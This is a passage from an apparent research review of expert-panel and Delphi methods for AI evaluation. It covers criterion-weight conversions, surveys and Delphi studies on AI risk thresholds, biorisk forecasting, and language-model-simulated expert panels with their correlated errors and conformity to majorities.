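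A Delphi complicates this because panellists normally rate each criterion on its own, so the organisers have to convert the ratings into comparisons. Suppose the average ratings on a five-point scale are 4.8 for safety, 4.4 for accuracy and 4.0 for clarity. One conversion divides the ratings by each other, which makes safety 1.2 times as important as clarity (4.8/4.0). Another treats each gap of 0.4 points as one step on Saaty's scale. Safety is then twice as important as accuracy, accuracy twice as important as clarity, and safety three times as important as clarity.

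Now suppose chatbot X scores 60 for safety, 90 for accuracy and 95 for clarity, while chatbot Y scores 85, 75 and 60.

| Conversion | Safety | Accuracy | Clarity | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the ratings | 36.4% | 33.3% | 30.3% | 80.6 | 74.1 |
| One step per 0.4 points | 54.0% | 29.7% | 16.3% | 74.6 | 77.9 |

The same ratings make X the better chatbot under one conversion and Y under the other. Both conversions easily pass the consistency test, with ratios of 0 and about 0.008, so the test cannot be used to choose between them. The problem is that ratings of 4.8 and 4.0 show which criterion the panel values more, but not how many times more. Organisers who want weights should ask the panel to compare criteria directly, or at least publish the ranking under several conversions.

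A weighted total also lets good marks on one criterion make up for bad marks on another. Under the first conversion, chatbot X wins despite being much less safe, because it is accurate and writes clearly. If the panel would never accept that trade, a minimum safety score applied before any totals would express its view properly, which no set of weights can do.

### Whether following a standard improves evaluations

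Medical panels have since turned to language models. A consensus on evaluating clinical language models appeared in 2025, and the IMPACT Group (2026), in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, announced a "multinational consensus validation" of its framework for intensive care. The paper's keywords include content validity, the extent to which a set of items covers what it is supposed to cover. Researchers usually establish this by asking experts whether each item is relevant. A framework can therefore score very well on content validity without any evidence that hospitals using it choose better systems.

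Evaluation Cards has the same gap. It has a little evidence from users. One interviewee called it better than other ways of reviewing results, and another praised the time it saves. More systematic usability tests are planned, but a reader who saves time could still reach the wrong conclusion about a model. Reuel and colleagues also measure completeness, but this shows only whether information is present, not whether the testing behind it was good.

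Medicine's longer experience suggests that publishing a standard does not ensure that people follow it. *AI in Healthcare*, an account of a review of reporting guidelines for medical AI, reports that only a fraction of published studies fully adhere to best practice. Some guidelines came from broad consensus exercises and others from a few experts. Those for early, preclinical research were more often narrow and written without a comprehensive consensus procedure. The reviewers think the lack of universal, high-quality guidelines may contribute to poor adherence, but researchers could also ignore an excellent guideline if journals don't require it.

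The Evaluation Cards data could help separate these questions for AI. Temperature appears in about 6% of cases. If that share rose after the Evals-consensus list came out, and rose most among testers who had adopted it, the list would plausibly have changed what testers report. Showing that it makes their conclusions more reliable would take an experiment. Researchers could give 40 teams the same model and a benchmark with known faults, such as wrong answers in the key and a grader that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Half the teams, chosen at random, would follow the accepted practices, and the researchers would count the faults each team found and the hours it spent.

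The same design would work for the pilots that divided the Evals-consensus panel. An experiment could show how many faults a pilot catches, and at what cost, better than a third round of voting could, because these are factual questions.

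## Panels that estimate AI risks and propose thresholds

To decide which test result should stop a release, somebody has to judge how much harm the result implies and how much harm is tolerable. A list of good testing practices isn't enough to make these judgements. Since 2023, several groups of experts have tried to help with one or both.

### From a test score to a threshold

Suppose testers find that a model raises a novice hacker's chance of breaking into a company's network from 10% to 15%. If novices attempt 20 such attacks a year, the model adds one successful attack. If they attempt 2,000, it adds 100. The test result is the same in both cases, and it doesn't measure the number of attackers, the damage each one does, or how many of them the developer's safeguards would stop.

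*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) is a memo based on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative organised for experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Developers have mostly relied on capability tests because these are fairly simple to run. But a test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, since users may later get more out of it. To set a threshold, risk managers also need to know the likelihood and severity of the harm, which depend partly on who would misuse the model. Governments know more than AI companies about what malicious groups can do, so Caputo and colleagues suggest that public bodies supply that information.

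One proposal is to sort models into risk tiers, which are bands of expected harm with safeguards set in advance. For example, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might both be unacceptable. The tiers would use numbers like these wherever the evidence allows. Cyberattacks are a good candidate for numerical thresholds because victims already report many of them and minor harms will probably appear before major ones.

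For risks that are too uncertain for this, such as losing control of an AI system, Caputo and colleagues would write representative scenarios. A scenario that came true in full would mark the highest tier, and one that came true in part a lower tier. They would rely on capabilities alone only where scenarios don't work either. With scenarios, some of the harm has to occur before a model moves up a tier, which may be too late if the harm spreads quickly.

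Caputo and colleagues also want a safety margin that reflects the measurement error and grows with the severity of the tier. If a tier starts at a risk of 5% and the estimate could be wrong by two percentage points, a model with an estimated risk of 3% would belong in that tier. The margin works well for small errors, but if an estimate could be ten times too low, a model with an estimated risk of 0.5% would belong there too, and the tiers would no longer separate models very well.

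The memo contains no votes or ratings, so readers can't tell how many participants supported each proposal. It also leaves the acceptable level of risk to governments and public deliberation.

### What kinds of threshold experts support

Earlier surveys asked experts about practices rather than levels of risk. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with every statement. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. The researchers chose whom to invite, and many invitees already worked on AI safety or governance, so the survey is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think. The agreement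 across all 50 statements also gives companies little help in deciding what to do first.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger survey, published as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 experts, most of them from a network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. A public consultation, which had opened in July, attracted 45 participants. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). There was only one round, so nobody could revise an answer after reading other people's reasons.

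| Type of threshold | What defines it | Average support for having it | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Amount of computation used to train the model | 0.28 | Choosing which models need more scrutiny (0.68) |
| Capability | What the model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate | 1.13 | Deciding when to add safeguards (1.21) |
| Red line | Abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 | Deciding when to withdraw or shut down a system (1.07) |
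| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | Informing decisions about deployment (1.22) |

Of the 98 statements, the one on whether to have compute thresholds divided the experts most. Supporters like these thresholds because compute is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. Critics argue that as methods improve, developers can build dangerous models with less compute. Both sides could accept using compute to select models for testing, and most experts agreed that it should not be the only basis for calling a risk unacceptable (1.20). The experts also disagreed about whether to use a capability threshold to pause development and whether to set separate thresholds for open models, which anyone can download.

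Participants firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). They also opposed leaving thresholds entirely to governments (−0.42) and preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

Participants wanted risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions, but their average rating for a strict rule against deploying systems above the threshold was exactly 0. Most also agreed that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes these thresholds hard to set and apply (1.23). They seem not to trust the thresholds enough to make them binding.

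Participants from the private sector supported several proposals less than other participants did. On average, they slightly opposed using compute to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). They also gave less support to notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, against 1.33). These comparisons rest on very few people, since only about 25 participants said they worked in the private sector. The published averages for that group are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that the analysis included 12 or 24 of them.

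Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were appropriate and that their questionnaire may have implied they were. About 160 people answered the first question and about 113 the last, and people sceptical of thresholds may have been more likely to drop out. Even the most popular statements concern the type of threshold, so a regulator who accepted them all would still have to set the numerical values.

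### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report the largest attempt to estimate such numbers with a Delphi study. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, including fraud, loss of privacy, job losses and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

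Experts gave detailed ratings only for risks on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective efforts by companies and governments.

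The experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, it remained above 10% for five risks and at or above 5% for all 24. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Catastrophic harm under business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
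| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues asked for distributions because a single rating doesn't show how uncertain an expert is. Suppose one expert is sure that the harm will be substantial (level 3), while another thinks it equally likely to be negligible (level 1) or catastrophic (level 5). Both expect an average severity of 3, but the first sees no chance of catastrophe and the second sees a 50% chance, a difference that matters far more than the average when setting a safety threshold.

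### What counts as catastrophic

"Catastrophic" covers very different outcomes in this study. The severity scale has ten areas of harm, and an expert could have any of them in mind. More than a million deaths counts as catastrophic, and so does a financial loss of at least $100 billion, the collapse of democracy worldwide or a global loss of privacy. Even at $1 million per life, which is low by the standards of American regulators, a million deaths would equal $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. The 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks therefore covers any catastrophic outcome, not only mass death. Saeri and colleagues concede that the severity levels may not match across areas and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

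The financial scale also has a gap between "severe", which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which starts at $100 billion. The researchers raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot with six experts, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. An expert who adds up $10 billion a year over five years gets $50 billion, which falls in the gap. Some experts may have rounded such a total up and others down.

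*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's public summary of the study, claims that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". In the paper, Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below it. The tolerability guidelines they cite come from American agencies that manage dams. Dam engineers have records of past failures, and they define failure much more specifically than the study defines catastrophe.

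### How to read the averages

The published percentages are averages of the experts' distributions, a form of linear pooling, so a very worried minority can raise them a lot. Opinions on dangerous capabilities evidently varied widely. 120 people claimed expertise in that area, and if about that many rated it, the interval in the table implies a standard deviation of roughly 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below 0%, many experts must have given low figures while some gave very high ones. For example, if four-fifths had said 8% and the rest 75%, the average and spread would be almost the same as in the study, but the median would be 8%, below the 10% line.

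Saeri and colleagues note that self-selection may have raised the figures, since some experts nominated themselves and people may worry most about the risks they study. They also let every expert choose up to three top concerns from the whole list. No more than 26.8% chose any one risk, and over-reliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked only twentieth by severity. Group sizes also varied, and only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations.

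One of the 24 figures, for harm to AI systems themselves, means very little because the severity scale has no category for such harm and experts had to adapt the one for human and civil rights. Saeri and colleagues leave this risk out of their charts and advise against interpreting its low rating, yet they still count it when they report that all 24 risks are at least 5% likely to be catastrophic.

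The 18 figures also do not show how likely at least one catastrophe is. If the risks were independent, the probability would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the less likely catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one, it would be about 22%. The definitions of the risks overlap too, since a biological weapon designed with AI belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

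### Agreement about who is exposed and who should act

Saeri and colleagues used a consensus rule only for ratings on ordinary five-point scales. Experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing it. According to the methods section, an item reached consensus if at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% equalled it. A supplement gives the second threshold as 50%, and the captions mention only the 90% condition.

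The discrepancy can change whether an item passes. Suppose that eleven of twenty experts rate an item 4, four rate it 3, four rate it 5 and one rates it 1. Nineteen ratings (95%) are within one point of the median, and eleven (55%) equal it. The item passes if 50% of ratings must equal the median and fails if 60% must.

It also affects one of the study's conclusions, that experts agree most at the extremes. Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81% of the vulnerability items with a median of 5 but only 14% of those with a median of 3. If the median is 5, at least half the experts gave a 5, so the item nearly meets the second condition. If the median is 3, the experts may be evenly split between 2, 3 and 4. The rule may therefore have produced part of the pattern. If the researchers applied only the 90% condition, their finding is more impressive, because both 2s and 4s count as agreement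 with a median of 3, while only 4s are adjacent to a median of 5. The data are public, so other researchers could check.

The experts considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. They assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Only nine experts, 4% of those who named their type of employer, worked for a leading AI company, so the views on such companies' responsibilities come largely from people outside them.

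The responsibility rating also combined three questions: who ought to act, who is able to, and whose actions contribute to the harm. An expert might think a cloud provider could easily stop a misuse but has no duty to. Values also played a part. One panellist compared AI to a knife and argued that at some point the user becomes more responsible than the manufacturer, while another wanted to concentrate on companies "upstream". Saeri and colleagues regard the disagreement about responsibility as mostly normative and the disagreement about vulnerability as mostly factual.

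### What happened between the rounds

Panellists saw histograms of the group's ratings, along with other experts' comments and summaries of them, and could then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how many people changed theirs, in which direction or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experts' ratings were close from the start or converged after the feedback, which matters because agreement before feedback is better evidence.

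The organisers also pre-filled each new questionnaire with the panellist's previous answers. This saved time in a very long survey, but it makes unchanged ratings hard to interpret, because the expert may have read the opposing arguments and rejected them, or may have just clicked through to the end.

An AI model wrote some of the summaries. In a published example about AI systems pursuing their own goals, the summary began with experts who predicted substantial to severe harm and only near the end mentioned those who found the risk implausible. Panellists could open the full comments, but busy ones may have read only the summary. The research team says it checked all AI-generated content. Publishing every summary next to the comments it condensed would be better still, since experiments with doctored feedback show how easily organisers can shift a panel's judgements.

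Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would change little, AI may not have increased the risks, and people may associate AI with them simply because it is becoming part of almost everything.

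One of the panellists had raised a similar problem during the study. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate kidney function, and some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients. These patients then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The panellist asked whether all those deaths should count as harm, or only the difference from what would have happened otherwise. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover, the difference might be small.

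The right measure for a release threshold is the difference between the harm expected with AI and without it, because withholding a model prevents only the harm it would have added. Experts could have interpreted the panel's figures as either total or added harm, though Grilo's question doesn't prove that the figures are too high. Asking for separate estimates with and without AI would have removed the ambiguity.

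### Linking a test result to a probability of harm

A developer who wants to set a capability threshold needs to know how much the risk rises if a model passes a particular test. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this question for biological weapons in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, both as things stood and if AI had gained certain abilities.

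The median expert put the probability at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to 0.4%. These estimates are much closer to a usable threshold than the Delphi study's broad categories because they link a specific test result to a specific harm and show how much safeguards might reduce the risk.

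A median alone can hide a large minority who see a serious danger. If six of ten experts estimate the risk at 0.3% and the other four at 5%, the median is 0.3% but the average is about 2.2%. Because Saeri and colleagues used averages and the Forecasting Research Institute used medians, their figures would not be directly comparable even if they had asked about the same harm. Organisers should publish both the median and the average.

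SaferAI, a French non-profit, has worked on the same problem for cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues describe a pilot study in which experts estimated probabilities using results from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI models. The researchers consider the method promising but think it needs improvement.

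Such estimates can be used to calculate expected harm. Suppose an attack has three steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, so the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. Experts look at the hardest exercise a model can solve and judge that the model's help would raise the second probability to 0.4, which doubles the overall success rate to 8%. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected annual damage rises from $40 million to $80 million.

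Breaking the problem into steps lets critics challenge one step without rejecting the whole estimate. But errors multiply. If each of the three probabilities is 1.5 times too high, the result is about 3.4 times too high. The calculation also leaves out anything outside the scenario, such as criminals making more attempts because the model has made attacks cheaper.

### A question that experts may have misread

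The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a panel of experts who forecast how AI will develop. One of its reports originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. The blogger titotal, following up a criticism by another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out that panellists had instead been asked what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

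The two questions can have very different answers. An expert might put the probability of rapid progress at 23%, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Overall, she should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute scores forecasts by their squared error, so her best answer is 36%. If it used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

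It seems unlikely that many respondents worked this out, especially as the question was three and a half pages long. One superforecaster on the panel admitted he had misread it. So some of the answers are probably beliefs about AI and others are predictions about the panel, and nobody can tell which are which.

The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas the panel's votes can be counted and used to score the forecasts. It added that this was one of 18 questions and that its main findings had other support. titotal accepts much of this but objects that two people can give the same answer for different reasons. One might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, while another might answer 50% because she thinks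 the panel will choose at random.

To solve this, titotal suggests asking experts for both their own probability and a prediction about the panel. Organisers who try to detect false consensus by asking panellists to predict their colleagues' answers should also ask for both.

Bouchard also objected that the scenarios could anchor the experts' answers. Even LEAP's "slow" scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. At the time, forecasts on Metaculus were for a reliable, general household robot to arrive in mid-2032. Experts who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option that matched their view, and the descriptions may have raised the amount of progress that all the experts considered normal. Bouchard has no experimental evidence for this effect, but the institute could test it by giving a random half of the panel a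 slower scenario to start from.

### Why outcomes rarely settle the matter

Most of the probabilities in these studies can't be checked. If no catastrophe from dangerous capabilities occurs by September 2030, an estimate of either 21.5% or 1% could still have been right. Five years without a catastrophe from any of the risks would count against the panel's estimates if the risks were independent, but they are probably correlated, so the evidence would be much weaker.

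People would not agree on whether some outcomes had happened. For example, the severity scale includes a global breakdown of truth and trust, for which there is no accepted test. The estimates may also affect what happens. If governments respond to the study by imposing strict safeguards, the business-as-usual scenario will never take place.

Comparing the figures with other forecasts doesn't solve this. Saeri and colleagues write that their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". For an estimate of 10%, that means anywhere from 1% to 100%. They also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did, but those outcomes are too far in the future to show which group was right.

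The agreement between these projects is not independent confirmation either, because some of the people behind them work closely together and may well share the same errors. Of the 15 people who wrote the risk-tier memo, three also wrote the report on the thresholds survey, and four others co-wrote the Delphi study. Most of the Delphi study's authors were also panellists in it.

A panel's forecasts can still be checked where the outcome is known. In the biological weapons study, most experts expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had apparently already done so when the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it in 2025. The experts' estimate of 1.5% could still be too high or too low, but a developer who had relied on their timing would have prepared the safeguards at least five years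 late.

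## Expert panels simulated by language models

A human panel can update its forecasts when they become outdated, but reconvening it is slow and can be expensive. A three-round Delphi typically takes three to four months, and its experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. AI models change faster than that. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language models' performance, has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

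Some researchers have therefore tried replacing the experts with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a simulated panel on ten ransomware questions in about eleven minutes. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

### How Scalable Delphi works

The organisers write a briefing with the question, the assumptions and the evidence, as they would for human experts. They assign one language model five roles. For cybersecurity, the roles were a defender with ten years' experience, an analyst who takes malware apart, a researcher in AI security, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. In the first round, the model answers separately in each role, giving an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.

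A language model also acts as mediator and writes the controlled feedback, which covers the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower figures. In the second round, each simulated panellist revises or confirms its estimate. The organisers usually take the mean or median of these estimates.

### Tests against known answers

Nobody can observe the true probability that a given kind of attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on numbers they could check. They used three benchmarks that report how often various AI agents complete hacking tasks. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others.

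Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents' results. The correlation between estimated and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. On one benchmark, part of this correlation came from the panel correctly estimating that agents repair software flaws far more often than they discover them. Within a single type of task on that benchmark, the correlation was only 0.71.

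The models' estimates were good in these tests, but the tests used only one round, so they don't show whether feedback and revision improve the estimates. The panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. On the largest benchmark, the biggest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent in the briefing. This is worrying because a developer deciding whether to release its most capable model yet would need this kind of estimate.

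Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether the estimates responded to evidence. With the names of the agents and benchmarks removed, the correlation was −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. With full information, it rose to 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' identities, so the models may have memorised the results. But when Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall the success rates on one benchmark directly, their answers were off by 13 to 19 points. Errors were only slightly larger for agents whose results appeared after the models' training data ended.

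### Comparison with human panels

The next test compared simulated panels with human ones. In the SaferAI pilot study on cyberattacks, two human panels had differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.0 points, so it must have differed from the second by at least 11.6. How well a simulated panel matches human experts can therefore depend on which experts the researchers recruited.

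A larger comparison used the ransomware questions from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The simulated panels' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities but not for quantities with no upper limit. The table shows their median estimates for the most capable AI system considered. The last row is the product of the first two.

| Quantity | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
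|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two models' totals differ by a factor of nearly 19, although both panels had the same roles and briefing. Lorenz and Fritz looked for an explanation in the panels' written reasons and found that both mentioned the same constraints, such as law enforcement, but derived very different numbers from them.

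The 2025 ransomware study also simulated its own experts, an approach that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes alongside a Delphi process with human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. But their estimates varied less than those of the human experts and did not consistently imply more risk from more capable AI. According to the study, the simulated panel may have underestimated the total risk.

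Lorenz and Fritz found larger gaps outside cybersecurity. Both models gave a median estimate of about 65 mm for how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by 2050 under strong warming, compared with 120 mm from human specialists. When the briefing included newer observations, GPT-5.1's medians for various years fell by 11% to 28%. The panel's estimates evidently change with new evidence, but nobody knows whether they changed by the right amount.

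### An outlier gives way

One of the ransomware questions shows what can go wrong between rounds. Panellists had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. Their briefing gave an average of $550,000 among victims who pay and a payment rate of 30%. Human experts started from $550,000, the figure the organisers wanted. With each model, four of the five simulated panellists multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, arguably reading the question more literally.

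In the Claude panel, the fifth panellist first answered $575,000. The mediator then reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher. The panellist cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and should moderate its answer. Its counterpart in the GPT panel kept its figure and correctly guessed that the others were counting victims who don't pay.

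Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran both panels again, and every panellist started within 6% of $550,000. Such a quick repair is an advantage over a human Delphi, where a badly worded question can waste months. But the problem showed up as a gap between the simulated and human answers, and without a human panel, a four-to-one majority would have looked like near agreement. The Claude panellists' written reasons did not reveal the problem either, because they did not mention the multiplication. It appeared only in the model's longer reasoning record, which other panellists never see.

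### Weights without a true answer

In *PSI-Delphi*, Khan and Prithula use simulated experts for a question of values. In their example, a panel of three models (Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3) judged how strongly the regulation of AI in education should protect six things, including students, data, institutions and the reliability of knowledge. Each model had to restate the task to show that it understood it, then scored the six items from 5 to 10. Next, the models read one another's scores and reasons, without names attached, and revised their own.

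The final weights ranged from 5.67 for institutions to 10 for people. Khan and Prithula report an intraclass correlation of 0.92 in the first round, which they rate as excellent. After revision, the models gave identical scores on four items.

The first-round intraclass correlation is probably too high. One of the models listed its earlier scores when it revised them, and for five of the six items these differ from the scores in the published table. Its first-round reasons fit the listed scores, so the table seems to show its scores under the wrong headings. The listed scores put institutions above both data and educational processes. With these scores, the intraclass correlation is about 0.75.

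That model then changed all five scores and matched another panellist on five of the six items. The other panellist had changed nothing, citing the high agreement as a reason. The final weights are therefore almost the same as that panellist's first answers, differing by at most 0.33.

No true value exists for these weights to match, and they can't serve as a fair compromise, because no student or teacher took part. Khan and Prithula accept that language models lack lived experience and have less legitimacy in regulation. They recommend the method for early scoping and for testing how much a result depends on the weights, with human experts checking anything important.

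### A model beside a human panel

A less drastic option is to keep the human experts and use a model to support them. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tested this at Google Research with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first gave Gemini 40 statements from six published consensus exercises and told it to use only earlier evidence. It fully agreed with the published conclusion on 38 (95%), although the paper's discussion section reports 84% of 32 items. Gemini's training may also have included the published conclusions, and telling it which sources to use doesn't erase that training.

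Speed and Metwally then asked Gemini and six sleep specialists to rate 20 statements on insomnia. Gemini's rating was on the same side as that of most specialists for 19 of them. The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping drugs, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. The specialists often argued from experience or from what was practical, which Gemini never did. A standard for chatbots also depends on that kind of knowledge, such as how a frightened patient is likely to read a disclaimer.

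Two further panels of six experts covered exercise training, and Gemini answered separately as a source of published evidence. The experts on endurance running reached consensus on 92% of 143 items, but they completed only one round, and some of this agreement came from a lenient category called "conditional consensus". Experts who gave different ratings still counted as agreeing if their reasons showed when each view applied. In the strength training study, 94 of 159 items fell into this category. Writing down such conditions is useful for a rubric, but here one facilitator decided which disagreements the conditions resolved.

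*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves more of the work to AI. Pairs of AI agents search the medical literature and extract data for clinical guidelines, and human experts step in at critical points or when the agents disagree. Removing both the experts and the automatic checks reduced agreement with official ratings of the evidence from 86% to 69%. Even with the checks, about 2% of the extracted data was wrong, always because a number was missing. The automatic check flags only mismatches between the two agents, so it missed these omissions.

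### Ten roles do not make ten experts

Shared mistakes are an even bigger problem when a single model plays the whole panel. In the ransomware study, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After feedback, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the SaferAI comparison, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's average by only two or three points.

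Giving a language model an expert role may mainly change how its answers sound. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions. The roles made answers seem more expert and better organised, but also less readable and less direct, with little overall gain in quality.

Using different models helps only partly, because they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges by the formula given earlier. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People also share errors,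 but to a lesser degree. Kohli estimates that human panels of similar size were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A mix of stronger and weaker models made less correlated errors, but the majority vote of the three strong models was more accurate.

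A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

There is less evidence on one model given several prompts. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, compared 21 combinations of models and prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If the errors of ten roles on one model correlated at 0.53, the roles would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent experts. This is only a rough guide, because the study tested labelling without expert roles. Hossain and colleagues also found that errors were more similar within a family on one dataset but less similar on another.

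### Yielding to a stated majority

Feedback can make simulated panellists still more alike. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced a benchmark for conformity among language models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The models switched to it in 13.3% of trials. Asking them to reason first reduced this to 6.7%. Both figures are well below the rate of about 32% in the classic experiments on people.

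The models conformed more often, in 17.4% of trials, when they were told the others were also AI assistants. Organisers of a simulated Delphi should therefore avoid telling panellists that the other members are also AI. Dissenters may also be less useful than in a human group. One correct ally greatly reduces conformity in people, but an ally from the same group as the majority made no clear difference to the models' conformity.

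These tasks had a single right answer, and Soffer and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models. Still, the Claude panellist that gave up its ransom estimate was a capable model and had a sound reason for that estimate.

### When AI helps to set the standard for AI

When a simulated panel writes a standard for other AI systems, the standard may have the same gaps as the panel's underlying model. For example, a panel's rubric for a medical chatbot might omit a dangerous drug interaction because the model lacks that information. A chatbot based on a similar model will make the same mistake, and the rubric won't penalize it. Kohli avoided a newer benchmark because, in some categories, its "correct" labels came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, so similar models would have been judged against labels from their own model families.

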